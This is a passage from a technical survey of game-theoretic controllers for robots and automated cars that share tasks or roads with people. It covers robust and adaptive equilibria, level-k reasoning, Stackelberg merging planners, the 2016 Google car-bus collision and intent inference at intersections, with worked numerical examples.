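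According to Drnach and Ting, the 2019 robot coped in simulation with a person whose strategy changed slowly, like someone regaining strength, and with one whose strategy varied a lot, as can happen after an injury. With healthy volunteers, it helped more when the person was too weak to complete the reach, and it shifted automatically from helping to competing as the person improved. A designer can change the robot's behaviour by changing how it treats errors. A robot that tolerates some error leaves the person to correct the rest, which keeps people from slacking off, while one that increases errors makes the task harder. *How game theory can bring humans and robots closer together* (Vowles, 2019) lists sports training, rehabilitation after a stroke and shared driving as possible uses.

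This robot's partner does not have to be rational, but their corrections must be roughly proportional to the error, the robot must already know their goal, and their behavior must change slowly enough for the robot's estimate to keep up.

The evidence on whether people play the equilibrium in such tasks is mixed. Musić and Hirche cite experiments by Braun and colleagues in which two people who interacted through movement converged on Nash equilibria. They also object that studies of human reaching do not support the cost that Li and colleagues assumed for the person, and cite a finding by Inga and colleagues that people's costs change when they share a task with a machine. In Musić and Hirche's own test, a person and a motorised handle followed a moving point on a screen for a minute. They conclude that the players had found an equilibrium because tracking improved with the robot's help and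 the robot's gains settled at constant values. But the robot computes its gains from its estimate of the person's gains, so steady gains show that the estimate had stopped changing, not that the person was playing a best response.

A later controller predicts the person's actions only as far ahead as the person is likely to plan. Hafs, Farr and colleagues report in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* that the interaction stayed stable with every participant and reduced their effort. The participants also adapted to the robot, each with an individual style that stayed consistent over time. So people respond to a robot partner's policy, but an equilibrium also requires that they respond optimally.

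### While the estimate is still poor

At the start of a task, the robot has few measurements, and many different gains could explain them. In *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues (2025) keep all of these gains instead of picking the best guess. The robot is given a limit on the size of any disturbance, including the person's departures from a fixed gain. Each measurement rules out the gains that would have required a larger disturbance. The remaining gains form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The robot then chooses its own gain so that the system is stable at every corner, using the same mathematical measure of the remaining error for all of them. The stability condition is linear in the person's gain, so if it holds at the corners, it holds everywhere between them.

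Bianchin and colleagues simulated a person guiding a 6 kg robot arm to a target. With enough data, the robot's two gains settled at 14.10 and 12.52, close to the equilibrium values of 13.81 and 12.05. They then stopped the learning after six measurements and tested the four most extreme partners consistent with the data. The set-based controller stabilised the system with all four, but a controller based on the average estimate went unstable.

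They also point out that earlier adaptive controllers, including the 2019 one, guarantee convergence to an equilibrium only if both players adapt by the same rule, which no one can guarantee of a person. Their own guarantee instead assumes that disturbances stay within the limit. If a person suddenly changes how they act by more than that limit, the robot may rule out the person's actual gain. The simulated person never made such a sudden change, because Bianchin and colleagues programmed it to settle gradually into its equilibrium gain.

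### How little margin the equilibrium leaves

The earlier example of a brittle equilibrium, in which two players push a growing number towards zero, is small enough to solve by hand. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, write it as

$$x_{t+1}=1.05\,x_t+u^1_t+u^2_t$$

Each player is penalized for the square of their own effort at every step and the square of the error at the end, but not for errors before then.

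Suppose one player uses gain $k$, and write $a=1.05+k$ for the growth factor that the other player is left with. Over a long horizon, the Riccati equation says that if $a$ is above 1, the best response is a gain of $1/a-a$, which turns the growth factor $a$ into a shrinking factor $1/a$. If both players have the same costs, the equilibrium gain has to be a best response to itself:

$$k=\frac{1}{1.05+k}-(1.05+k)$$

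The solution is about −0.033. If both players use it, the number is multiplied by 0.984 each step, so it shrinks toward zero. If the robot uses it and the person does nothing, the multiplier is 1.017, and the number grows about fivefold in 100 steps. If the person makes half the equilibrium effort, the multiplier is almost exactly 1, so the number never shrinks to zero.

The margin is small because each player relies on the other to do some of the correcting. A player acting alone would use a gain of −0.098, which would multiply the number by 0.952. The two equilibrium gains add up to only −0.066, so the pair corrects less than either player would alone.

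### An imagined adversary

Velasevic and colleagues propose that a player should plan against an imagined adversary who takes the partner's place. The adversary tries to make the player's cost as large as possible, but pays a penalty for straying from what the partner would do at equilibrium. For player 1 in the example, with $Q$ the weight on the final error, the problem is

$$\min_{u^1}\ \max_{d}\ \ Q\,x_T^2+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[(u^1_t)^2-m\,(d_t-u^2_t)^2\right]$$

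where the adversary's action $d$ replaces $u^2$ in the dynamics. The number $m$ sets the level of robustness. When $m$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to stray and the solution is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. As $m$ falls, the adversary grows stronger, and the method moves towards planning against a fully adversarial person. If $m$ is too low, the adversary can make the cost infinite and there is no solution. In this example, that happens below about 1.10 over a long horizon.

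Velasevic and colleagues define a strategically robust dynamic equilibrium as one in which each player's policy is the best one against that player's own imagined adversary. They prove that, under conditions a designer can check during the calculation, exactly one such equilibrium remains an equilibrium from every state the game can reach. The policies are again linear gains from coupled Riccati equations, with an extra gain for each adversary, so the robot's computation during the task is no harder than before.

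With $m$ at 1.2 for player 1 and no robustness for player 2, the error is multiplied by 0.464 at each step. Player 1's gain is −0.586, which is the right gain against an imagined partner who pushes the error outwards with a gain of 0.488. Even with that partner, the error would shrink by 5 percent a step. The real partner sees the error vanishing quickly and has no reason to act, so their gain falls to zero and player 1 achieves the factor of 0.464 alone.

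The table compares three robot gains over a long horizon. The fourth column gives the partner's gain at which the number stops shrinking; a positive gain means the partner pushes the number the wrong way. The last column gives the robot's effort penalty, starting from an error of 1, when the partner responds in their own best interest.

| Robot's policy | Robot's gain | Factor if partner does nothing | Partner's gain at which shrinking stops | Robot's cost |
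|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.033 | 1.017 | −0.017 | 0.034 |
| Acts as if alone | −0.098 | 0.952 | +0.048 | 0.103 |
| Robust, $m=1.2$ | −0.586 | 0.464 | +0.536 | 0.437 |

The robust player's cost is about 13 times the Nash cost. A designer worried only about an inattentive partner could get enough protection at three times the Nash cost by having the robot ignore the partner altogether. The further increase in tolerance, roughly tenfold from +0.048 to +0.536, protects against a partner who actively pushes the wrong way. That might be worth the added cost with a driver who misreads a skid, but hardly with a patient who is just tired.

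Velasevic and colleagues also simulated a three-step game without the 5 percent growth, starting from an error of 1. They shifted player 2's policy towards that of player 1's imagined adversary, up to a cap. The Nash policy performed best with no disturbance but got worse quickly as the cap rose, while the robust policy got worse much more slowly. A second simulation had five nodes connected in a star, each with a target value to reach. The central node used the robust policy, and two of the four outer nodes followed the policy of its imagined adversary. The robust policy again held up better than the Nash policy. Both tests favour the robust policy because the disturbances were exactly the kind it was designed to handle.

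In a third, fairer test, Velasevic and colleagues added a random constant drift to player 2's actions in the three-step game and repeated the game 100,000 times. Hedging with $m$ at 1.2 helped most in the bad runs, lowering the 95th percentile of player 1's cost from 10.80 to 8.12. It lowered the median from 1.35 to 1.26 but made the good runs worse, raising the 5th percentile from 0.04 to 0.32.

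### When robustness costs nothing

In some games, robustness lowered the players' total cost even though nobody deviated. Velasevic and colleagues call this a "free lunch" and found it in both the three-step game and the network. They explain that each player guards against the other's slacking by working harder, which brings the state closer to the target and benefits both.

The three-step game shows why hedging lowers the total cost. At the Nash equilibrium, the players finish 0.18 from the target at a total cost of 0.185. If they planned as a team, the total would be 0.154, because each would take into account how their effort helps the other. When both players hedge with $m$ at 1.2, they finish 0.03 from the target and the total falls to 0.165. This removes about two thirds of the extra cost caused by each player relying on the other.

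If only player 1 hedges at that level, player 2 stops contributing and the total rises to 0.374, nearly all of which player 1 bears. Milder one-sided hedging still lowers the total a little, to 0.180 when $m$ is 5. A robot that hedges alongside a person who doesn't is an example of one-sided hedging, so its designer can expect this smaller reduction at best.

### What people prefer to hold

A robot that corrects so strongly that its partner can stop trying is a poor choice for rehabilitation, where the effort is the purpose of the exercise. It may also be unpleasant to hold. Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, tested this with 12 people and a haptic device, a motorised stylus that can push back against the hand. The participants followed a moving point in three dimensions for 60 seconds at a time, with eight kinds of assistance. The robot's cost included a penalty for departing from the person's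 own command:

$$\tau\,(u_R-\alpha u_H)^\top S\,(u_R-\alpha u_H)$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the person's command and $S$ weights the directions of movement. At $\tau=0$ the robot uses the controller Inui and Ryu call "hard Nash", and as $\tau$ grows it goes along more with whatever the person does. They also tested a conventional "virtual fixture", which pulls the stylus firmly towards the point. Conflict energy is the work the robot does directly against the person's movement.

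| Assistance | Tracking error | Conflict energy | Workload (0–100) | Sense of control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | 9 mm | 0.053 J | 44.0 | 2.05 |
| $\tau=0$ | 9 mm | 0.040 J | 43.9 | 2.68 |
| $\tau=2$ | 9 mm | 0.012 J | 26.8 | 5.39 |
| $\tau=8$ | 14 mm | at most 0.014 J | 57.8 | 6.18 |
| None | 15 mm | 0 J | 65.0 | 6.37 |

At $\tau=2$, people tracked the point as accurately as they did with the firm controllers, but found the work much easier and felt far more in control. Each participant had a single session and only a minute with each setting, so the study can't show how people adapt over time.

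The "hard Nash" setting is also less of an equilibrium than its name suggests, because its formula has no term for the person's gain. The robot therefore acts much like the player in the second row of the earlier table, who does the job as if alone. So the experiment shows how firmly people like a robot to push, but gives little evidence about whether they play a Nash equilibrium.

Softness and robustness require opposite behavior from the robot. Inui and Ryu note that as $\tau$ becomes very large, stability depends more and more on the person. This was acceptable in their task because a damped stylus comes to rest when the person lets go. But in the example where the number grows by 5 percent a step, a robot that went along with a passive partner would let the error grow.

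### When each player expects the other to do the work

Level-k reasoning produces this failure even when both partners are willing to work. In the same 5 percent example, a level-0 player uses the solo gain of −0.098. A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner, who would already shrink the number by 5 percent a step. Since errors before the end aren't penalized, the level-1 player does almost nothing until the last few steps. A level-0 player and a level-1 player succeed together, but two level-1 players each wait for the other, and the number grows by 5 percent a step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. Two level-0 players duplicate each other's effort, which wastes energy but is safe because the number shrinks to 0.855 times its value each step.

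Higher levels of reasoning don't solve this. A level-2 player expects the partner to do nothing, so the best response is −0.098 again, and a level-3 player returns to zero. The levels alternate forever and never reach the Nash gain of −0.033. Over a long horizon, the pairs of gains (−0.098, 0) and (0, −0.098) are also equilibria, in which one player does all the steadying. As at the single-lane bridge, there are two lopsided equilibria and a shared one, and the players can fail if each chooses the lopsided one that suits them.

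The alternation comes from the players' cost functions. If each player's cost also includes the squared error at every step, the gains from level 0 upwards are −0.66, −0.20, −0.50 and −0.30, converging to an equilibrium gain of −0.375. Leaving all the work to the other player then raises a player's own cost, and a mismatch in levels does much less harm. Two level-1 players, each with a gain of −0.20, shrink the number to 0.65 times its previous value at each step.

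### Estimating the partner's level during the task

The controller in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, from Tampere University, estimates which level its partner is using. Before the task, the designer builds a bank of five policies for the person. The first ignores the robot. Each later policy is the person's best response to a robot that best responds to the person's previous policy. The systems in the paper are nonlinear, so the Riccati equations don't apply. Instead, the designer approximates each player's future cost with a weighted sum of six quadratic terms and adjusts the weights through simulated practice.

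During the task, the robot divides time into short intervals, of 0.06 or 0.1 seconds in the simulations. After each one it computes what would have happened if the person had used policy $j$ from the same starting state, given the robot's own known action. The gap between that path and the observed one is the residual $\rho_j$. The robot adds it to a running total and converts the totals into probabilities:

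$$R_j\leftarrow\lambda R_j+\rho_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{-\kappa R_j}}{\sum_q e^{-\kappa R_q}}$$

The forgetting factor $\lambda$ sets how much old evidence counts, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best-fitting policy. The robot needs no sensor for the person's force, because it infers the force from the motion.

It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all five policies, weighted by their probabilities. That cost covers the next interval plus an estimate $V$ of everything after it:

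$$u_R=\arg\min_{u}\ \sum_j p_j\left[\text{cost of the next interval}_j(u)+V\big(x_j'(u)\big)\right]$$

where $x_j'(u)$ is the state that would follow if the person used policy $j$. With a quadratic $V$ and a simple approximation of the motion, this has an exact solution that depends only on the average of the five predicted human actions. The calculation is fast, but the robot loses the information about how much the predictions disagree. If half the probability is on a person who pushes left and half on one who pushes equally hard to the right, the robot acts as it would with someone who does nothing.

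The estimate $V$ comes from the robot's infinite-level policy, which represents the Nash equilibrium. The controller therefore accounts for limited reasoning over the next fraction of a second, but assumes that the person and the robot both play the equilibrium when it estimates the value of the rest of the task.

The Tampere researchers tested it on two simulated systems, a standard nonlinear test problem and a two-joint robot arm that the person pushes at the tip. The simulated person drew a level at random in each interval from a fixed distribution, and the robot had to estimate that distribution. On the test problem, it came close within 8 seconds. For a person mostly at level 3, it estimated that level's share at 55.5 percent, and the true share was 55.7. On the arm, it was much less certain after a minute, with an estimate of 36 percent against a true share of 83, but it identified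 the most common level in all three cases.

The paper compares the robot's new response with two simpler rules that use the same probabilities. The first rule applies the stored response to the most likely level, and the second averages the stored responses. On the test problem, the new response made the robot's total cost 40 percent lower than the first rule did and 28 percent lower than the second. The robot's effort was 26, compared with 182 and 122 under the two rules, while the simulated person worked 4 to 8 percent harder.

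On the arm, the costs were 11 for the new response and about 978,000 and 221,000 for the two simpler rules. Differences that large suggest that the simpler rules nearly lost control of the arm before recovering. But the simpler rules also differ in using stored policies, with no equilibrium estimate of future cost, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from using the whole distribution.

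The estimator can describe a person only as a mixture of the five policies in its bank, as its designers acknowledge. The probabilities always add up to 1, even for someone who fits none of the policies. They depend only on the differences between the totals. With $\kappa$ at 1 and two policies, totals of 10 and 13 give the first policy a probability of 95 percent, as would totals of 0 and 3. The robot's confidence is the same in both cases, although neither policy predicts the person well when the totals are 10 and 13. The size of the smallest residual would reveal the poor fit, but the formula discards it.

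A person with a different goal is also outside the bank, because the controller assumes that the goal is known and fixed. A person who tires halfway through is outside it too, unless one of its policies happens to resemble tiredness. Even then the robot would be slow to detect the change, because the simulations set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives the first second of evidence as much weight as the latest. The simulated people had none of these problems, because the Tampere researchers drew them all from the same bank that the robot used to recognise them. The researchers also gave the robot perfect measurements of the state.

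## A car that counts on the other driver to give way

A car can use its own movements to change what another driver does. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that does this on purpose. The car acts as the leader in a Stackelberg game, choosing its path by predicting how the nearby driver would best respond. This can let it merge where a more cautious car would wait, but if the driver doesn't respond as predicted, the car may already be in the gap.

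### Planning through the other driver's reply

Each path that the car considers has its own best response from the driver, $\mathbf{u}_H^*$, so the planner has to solve one optimisation inside another. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, explains how the car does so in close to real time. It starts from a candidate path and improves it step by step, so it needs to know how its reward changes when it alters the path slightly:

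$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The first term is the effect that comes through the driver. A car that left it out would take the driver's path as fixed, as a player does at a Nash equilibrium. To compute it, Sadigh uses the fact that the slope of the driver's reward is zero at the driver's best response. Differentiating that condition gives

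$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The matrix in brackets measures how sharply the driver's reward falls when the driver leaves the best path. Because the formula inverts this matrix, the car predicts that it will have the most influence over drivers who care least about exactly which path they take. The method also follows only small changes in one reply, so it can miss a driver who would switch to a different one, such as accelerating past instead of braking.

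The driver's reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to other cars. Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. She then chose the weights that made this person's driving most probable, assuming the person was noisily rational. Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

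The planner learns the weights on the assumption that drivers often miss the best action, but then uses them to plan as though drivers never miss it. The recorded driver also never met a car that reacted, so the data include no negotiation over who goes first.

### Making people slow down, change lanes and go first

With a simulated driver who follows the model exactly, the car merges ahead, predicting that the driver will brake. In their poster for the paper, Sadigh and colleagues compare this with a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and waits to merge behind. At a four-way stop, the planner can make the car back up slightly so that the other driver goes first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation, and nobody programmed them as signals.

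In the thesis's test, ten people, each with at least two years' driving experience, used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the robot car was rewarded for making progress without colliding. In the experimental condition, it was also rewarded for having a particular effect on the person.

In the first scenario, the car was rewarded for slowing the person down. It merged in front, and people drove significantly slower than in the control condition. In the second, the car straddled two lanes to push the person into a third, and people moved left or right depending on which direction the reward favoured. In the third, the two cars met at an intersection, and significantly more people crossed first when the car's reward favoured their doing so. The main statistical test gave a p-value below 0.0001 in each scenario.

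Dragan, a co-author, later described the baseline as a car that treated the person as an obstacle. According to the thesis, however, the two conditions differed in the car's reward. The study therefore shows that a car planning this way can influence people in a chosen direction, but not that the best-response model predicts people better than another model would.

In the first scenario, the thesis plots the real drivers alongside a simulated driver who matches the model perfectly. The real drivers moved in the intended direction but did not follow the predicted path exactly. This gap makes little difference in a simulator, but it would matter more on a road, where the car would have chosen its path on the assumption that the other driver would follow the prediction exactly.

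### What the plan needs from the driver

The driver has to know what the car is about to do. Sadigh first describes a person who guesses the car's next moves from its past ones, then assumes that this guess matches the car's actual plan. She justifies this by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate correctly.

Even a one-second delay in noticing the merge can cause a collision. Suppose the car merges at 25 metres per second, 10 metres ahead of a driver doing 30. If the driver immediately brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 6.25 metres, leaving 3.75. If the driver takes a second to notice, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before braking begins, and the same braking is too weak to prevent a collision. The driver can still avoid it by braking at more than 2.5 metres per second squared, which is harder than the car planned for.

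The model also assumes that the driver treats the car's path as settled. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* acknowledges that this model would fail in adversarial situations. A real driver may speed up to close the gap, expecting the car to give way. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which Sadigh and Dragan co-wrote, criticises the approach for treating the human as "a pure follower".

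Finally, the driver has to choose the reply that is best under the reward the car has learned. That reward came from one person, and Sadigh notes that some drivers are more aggressive and would not brake when the car merged in front of them. Her next planner estimates the driver's reward during the drive, which a later section discusses.

The car replans at every step, so it can abandon its maneuver if the driver doesn't brake. But replanning helps only while there is still room to do so, and each new plan is based on the same assumptions about the driver.

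### Why a small mistake by the follower can cost the leader so much

The driver's reward peaks at the driver's best response, so it is nearly flat there and a small departure barely lowers it. The car's reward generally isn't flat at that point. If the driver brakes less than predicted by a small amount $e$, the driver's loss is therefore roughly proportional to $e^2$, while the car's is roughly proportional to $e$.

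Suppose that with an error of size $e$, the driver loses $e^2$ and the car loses $5e$. When $e$ is 0.1, the driver loses 0.01 and the car loses 0.5, which is 50 times as much. When $e$ is 0.01, the car loses only 0.05, but that is 500 times the driver's loss. The driver therefore has little reason to correct the error, even though the car would benefit much more from the correction.

The loss can also be large in absolute terms when the follower chooses between distinct actions. In *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020) study games that go on forever, in which each player's payoff is a long-run average. In their example, the leader chooses between two plans, which can be called bold and cautious.

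| Leader's plan | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | Best | 10 | 10 |
| Bold | Second best | 0 | 9 |
| Cautious | Best | 8 | – |

Against a follower who replies perfectly, the leader should be bold and earn 10. If the follower picks the second-best reply instead, the follower loses 1 and the leader loses 10. Balachander and colleagues can construct games in which a slightly suboptimal reply lowers the leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large amount.

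The bold plan beats a plan that reliably earns 8 only if the follower picks the best reply more than 80 percent of the time. For a noisily rational follower, this requires a beta above about 1.4. At a beta of 1, the follower picks the best reply 73 percent of the time, so the bold plan earns 7.3 on average.

A mistake about the follower's payoffs can do the same damage. If the follower's two replies to the bold plan are worth 10 and 9 in the model, but their true values are 9.45 and 9.55, a perfectly rational follower picks the second reply, which leaves the leader with nothing. This can't happen in zero-sum games, where the leader's guaranteed payoff falls by at most the largest error in the model's payoffs.

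Balachander and colleagues propose that the leader consider every reply that is nearly best for the follower and plan for the one that is worst for the leader. If the follower's payoff may fall short of its best by up to 1.2, the leader in the example should choose the cautious plan. That plan guarantees the leader more than 7.4 even if each payoff in the model is off by up to 0.6. However, the leader gets 2 less than it could have whenever the follower would have responded perfectly.

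Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, apply similar reasoning to the merging car. Suppose the driver's true reward $R_H^\dagger$ differs from the learned reward $R_H$ by less than $\delta$ for every path. The driver picks the path $\mathbf{u}$ that is best under the true reward, and the car expects $\mathbf{u}^*$, which is best under the learned one. Then

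$$R_H(\mathbf{u})>R_H^\dagger(\mathbf{u})-\delta\ \ge\ R_H^\dagger(\mathbf{u}^*)-\delta>R_H(\mathbf{u}^*)-2\delta$$

If a driver takes the best path under a reward within $\delta$ of the one the car learned, that path scores less than $2\delta$ below the best reply under the learned reward. Conversely, any path within that margin is the best one for some driver whose reward is within $\delta$ of the learned reward. A safety check can therefore search these paths for the one that is worst for the car, without listing every possible reward.

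In simulation, a collision became possible when the error $\delta$ reached 0.11 in a lane change and 0.025 at an intersection. These numbers depend on the scale of the reward, so Sadigh's thesis compares them with an estimate of the actual error. She asked a person to choose between paths in 100 pairs, then set $\delta$ at 0.1, with a stated confidence level of 0.74. The error the car should expect is therefore just within what it can tolerate in the lane change, but four times what it can tolerate at the intersection.

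### The bus on El Camino Real

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car hit a city bus in Mountain View, California, after predicting that the bus would give way. There is no evidence that the car used a Nash planner or any other form of game theory, but the collision shows what can happen when a car acts on a prediction that someone will yield.

According to the accident report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016), the car was about to turn right from the far right lane of El Camino Real, but sandbags blocked its way along the kerb. It let a few cars pass and then prepared to move left around the sandbags while a bus approached from behind.

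*Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly report by the Google self-driving project that later became Waymo, gives Google's account of the collision. The car angled back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 miles per hour and touched the side of the bus, which was travelling at 15. The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to slow or stop. Google wrote that "we clearly bear some responsibility", since there would have been no collision if the car had not moved.

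CBS News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus in California* reports that nobody was hurt and that the accident report did not address fault. Physics Today's *A Google self-driving car may have been at fault in an accident* (2016) adds that the test driver did not take control because they believed the bus would yield. The driver was supposed to catch the software's errors but had made the same wrong assumption about the bus.

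Google guessed that the bus driver expected the car to stay put. If so, the driver may have acted sensibly on a wrong belief. A leader's commitment can influence a follower only if the follower notices it, and the car's was easy to miss. The car was moving at about 0.9 metres per second and the bus at about 6.7, so the bus covered more than seven metres for every metre the car moved out.

After reviewing the collision and thousands of variations in its simulator, Google changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. This improves the prediction for an average bus, but it bases the chance of yielding on the type of vehicle, which is a poor guide to whether a particular driver has noticed the car. Someone driving a small car and looking the other way could cause the same collision.

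### Planning for a driver who isn't paying attention yet

A car could avoid all such errors by assuming that nobody will ever yield, but then it would often be stuck. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, propose a compromise based on defensive driving. The car assumes that the others are distracted for the first few seconds and that they then drive normally. It computes a Nash equilibrium, but of a game in which the other drivers' costs change partway through:

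$$J_i=\int_0^{T_{\text{adv}}} g_{\text{adv},i}\,dt+\int_{T_{\text{adv}}}^{T} g_{\text{coop},i}\,dt$$

Here $J_i$ is the total cost that the car attributes to driver $i$, $T$ is the planning horizon, and $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the length of the distracted period. Both cost rates can include penalties for leaving the lane centre, departing from a preferred speed and using the controls sharply, but they treat distance differently. During the distracted period, the driver's cost grows with the square of the distance to the car, so the imagined driver tries to get closer. Afterwards, distance adds to the cost only when the driver comes nearer than a set minimum.

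This is the ordinary equilibrium when $T_{\text{adv}}$ is zero, and the others are hostile throughout when it equals $T$. Chiu and colleagues limit how long an imagined adversary stays hostile, while Velasevic and colleagues' robust controller limits how far the adversary can stray from equilibrium play.

The simulations used a 15-second horizon. In the first scenario, two cars approach each other on a two-lane road, one heading north and the other south. With no distracted period, the northbound car stays close to its lane because it expects the other car to help avoid a collision. With a distracted period of 5 seconds, it swerves outward. A small swerve is enough because it delays any possible collision until after the 5 seconds, when the northbound car assumes the other driver no longer wants to collide.

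The second scenario adds a pedestrian crossing the road. The car is going straight through an intersection, and an oncoming car is about to turn left across its path. With a distracted period of 1 second, the car accelerates and swerves right to avoid the turning car, so defensive driving in this model can mean speeding up. The computer solved each problem in under a second, which suggests that a real car could replan as it drove.

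The hostile cost doesn't cover the worst case, although it may seem pessimistic because a distracted driver isn't trying to hit anyone. The imagined driver still weighs hostility against comfort and lane-keeping and must obey limits on speed and lane position, and the solver searches only for a local equilibrium. The method therefore makes the car more careful but doesn't guarantee safety, even during the distracted period.

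Chiu and colleagues did not test what happens when the distraction lasts longer than $T_{\text{adv}}$. Within a single plan, the car has no protection after that time, because the rest of the path relies on the driver's cooperation. Replanning helps because each new plan allows for another $T_{\text{adv}}$ seconds of inattention, however long the driver has already been inattentive.

This is enough only if the car still has time to get clear when it reacts. Suppose an oncoming driver has drifted into the car's lane, with 4 seconds to impact. An attentive driver would need 1 second to move back, and the car would need 3 seconds to pull clear. If $T_{\text{adv}}$ is 1 second, the car assumes each time it plans that the driver will be back in lane within 2 seconds. A car that moves only when its plan requires it stays in place until 2 seconds remain, which is too late. If $T_{\text{adv}}$ is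 2 seconds, the car starts to move with 3 seconds left and just gets clear.

In this example, the right length for $T_{\text{adv}}$ depends on how long the car takes to escape. Chiu and colleagues instead suggest choosing the longest $T_{\text{adv}}$ that changes the car's path only a little from the ordinary equilibrium. That rule limits the disruption to the car's journey, but it could select too short a period when an early manoeuvre is necessary. On El Camino Real, the car would have needed a period long enough for the bus to pass.

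A longer period makes the car give way more often, and other drivers may learn to exploit that. Chiu and colleagues suggest setting a different $T_{\text{adv}}$ for each road user, with longer periods for those already behaving erratically. They also suggest moving the hostile period to the end of the horizon in some situations, so that a car approaching an intersection would slow down in case another driver, though driving normally now, runs the red light later.

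## Two cars at an intersection, each wrong about the other's aims

Sadigh's merging car plans as though the other driver knew what it was about to do. Many controllers make a related assumption: they infer what a person wants from the person's actions, and assume that the person already knows what the robot wants. A person who is wrong about the robot's aims will respond sensibly to aims the robot doesn't have, and the robot will then draw false conclusions from those responses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Shall I Be Empathetic?*, simulated this problem with two cars at an intersection without signs or signals.

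### Private aims and a shared belief

Each car is either aggressive or cautious, and only the car itself knows which. Both types face the same very large penalty for a collision, but a cautious car's danger zone begins two car widths earlier, so it treats a near miss as a collision. Both types also prefer to accelerate and brake gently and to end at their starting speed. The cars start at 18 metres per second, each between 15 and 20 metres along its road, which leaves little time to react.

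Neither car knows how consistently the other picks its best action, so the model also gives each car a rationality parameter $\beta$ of 0.1 or 0.5. That makes four possible types per car and 16 possible pairs. The two cars share one belief, a table with a probability for each pair $z$. Every 0.05 seconds, both see what each car did and update the table by Bayes' rule:

$$p_{\text{new}}(z)\ \propto\ P(u_1\mid x,z)\,P(u_2\mid x,z)\;p_{\text{old}}(z)$$

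The probability of each car's action follows the noisily rational model:

$$P(u_i\mid x,z)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_i(x,u_i,u_j;\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two cars' aims under pair $z$, and $u_j$ is the other car's previous action. $Q_i$ is the total reward car $i$ would collect by taking action $u_i$ now if both cars then played the Nash equilibrium, each knowing both sets of aims. After each update, the program mixes in a little of the original belief so that one odd observation can't leave a pair's probability stuck at zero.

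Chen and colleagues compare two ways of reading the table. A "non-empathetic" car 1 assumes that car 2 knows its true type $z_1^*$. It therefore looks only at the four pairs that contain this type, and picks the most probable type for car 2 among them:

$$\tilde z_2=\arg\max_{z_2}\ p(z_2\mid z_1^*)$$

An "empathetic" car picks the most probable of all 16 pairs. That pair may assign the car itself the wrong type, which the car interprets as the other car's mistaken view of it. This estimator needs the whole table, so it takes more computing.

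When an empathetic car estimates the other car's aims, it accounts for the other car having acted on a mistake. To choose its action, it combines that estimate with its own true aims and uses the equilibrium values for a game in which both cars know these aims. It therefore plans as though the other car were no longer mistaken.

### How the wrong assumption misreads a slow advance

In *How Shall I Drive?*, an earlier paper from the same group at Arizona State University, Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019) trace one misreading step by step. An automated car is cautious, and the simulated human driver crossing its path is aggressive. At each step, each car chooses how far to go over the next 100 steps, from −1 (backing up) to 5 (full speed). At one moment in the run, the four combinations of aims have these equilibrium moves:

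| Automated car's aims | Driver's aims | Automated car's move | Driver's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | Aggressive | 0 | 5 |
| Aggressive | Cautious | 5 | 0 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 1 | 1 |

The driver moves by 1. Only the last row explains this, so an empathetic car concludes that the driver is aggressive and believes the car is aggressive too. A non-empathetic car knows that it is cautious and assumes that the driver knows this, so it considers only the first two rows, which predict a move of 0 or 5. The observed move of 1 is closer to 0, so the car concludes that the driver is cautious.

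In the simulation, the empathetic car stopped before reaching the area where the paths cross. The non-empathetic car kept switching between high and low speed for about 20 more steps before backing off.

Further evidence can make the misreading worse. Suppose that, because of noise, the driver moves by 1 with probability 0.9 when the table predicts 1, 0.09 when it predicts 0, and 0.01 when it predicts 5. Suppose also that each car initially has an 80 percent chance of being cautious, and that the automated car's own moves give nothing away. If the driver moves by 1 twice in the same situation, the two estimates of the chance that the driver is aggressive change like this:

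| | At first | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic car | 20% | 34% | 83% |
| Non-empathetic car | 20% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Because the non-empathetic car has ruled out the only explanation that fits, it becomes more certain of the wrong answer, and a designer who monitored its confidence would not notice the error.

### When allowing for error helped

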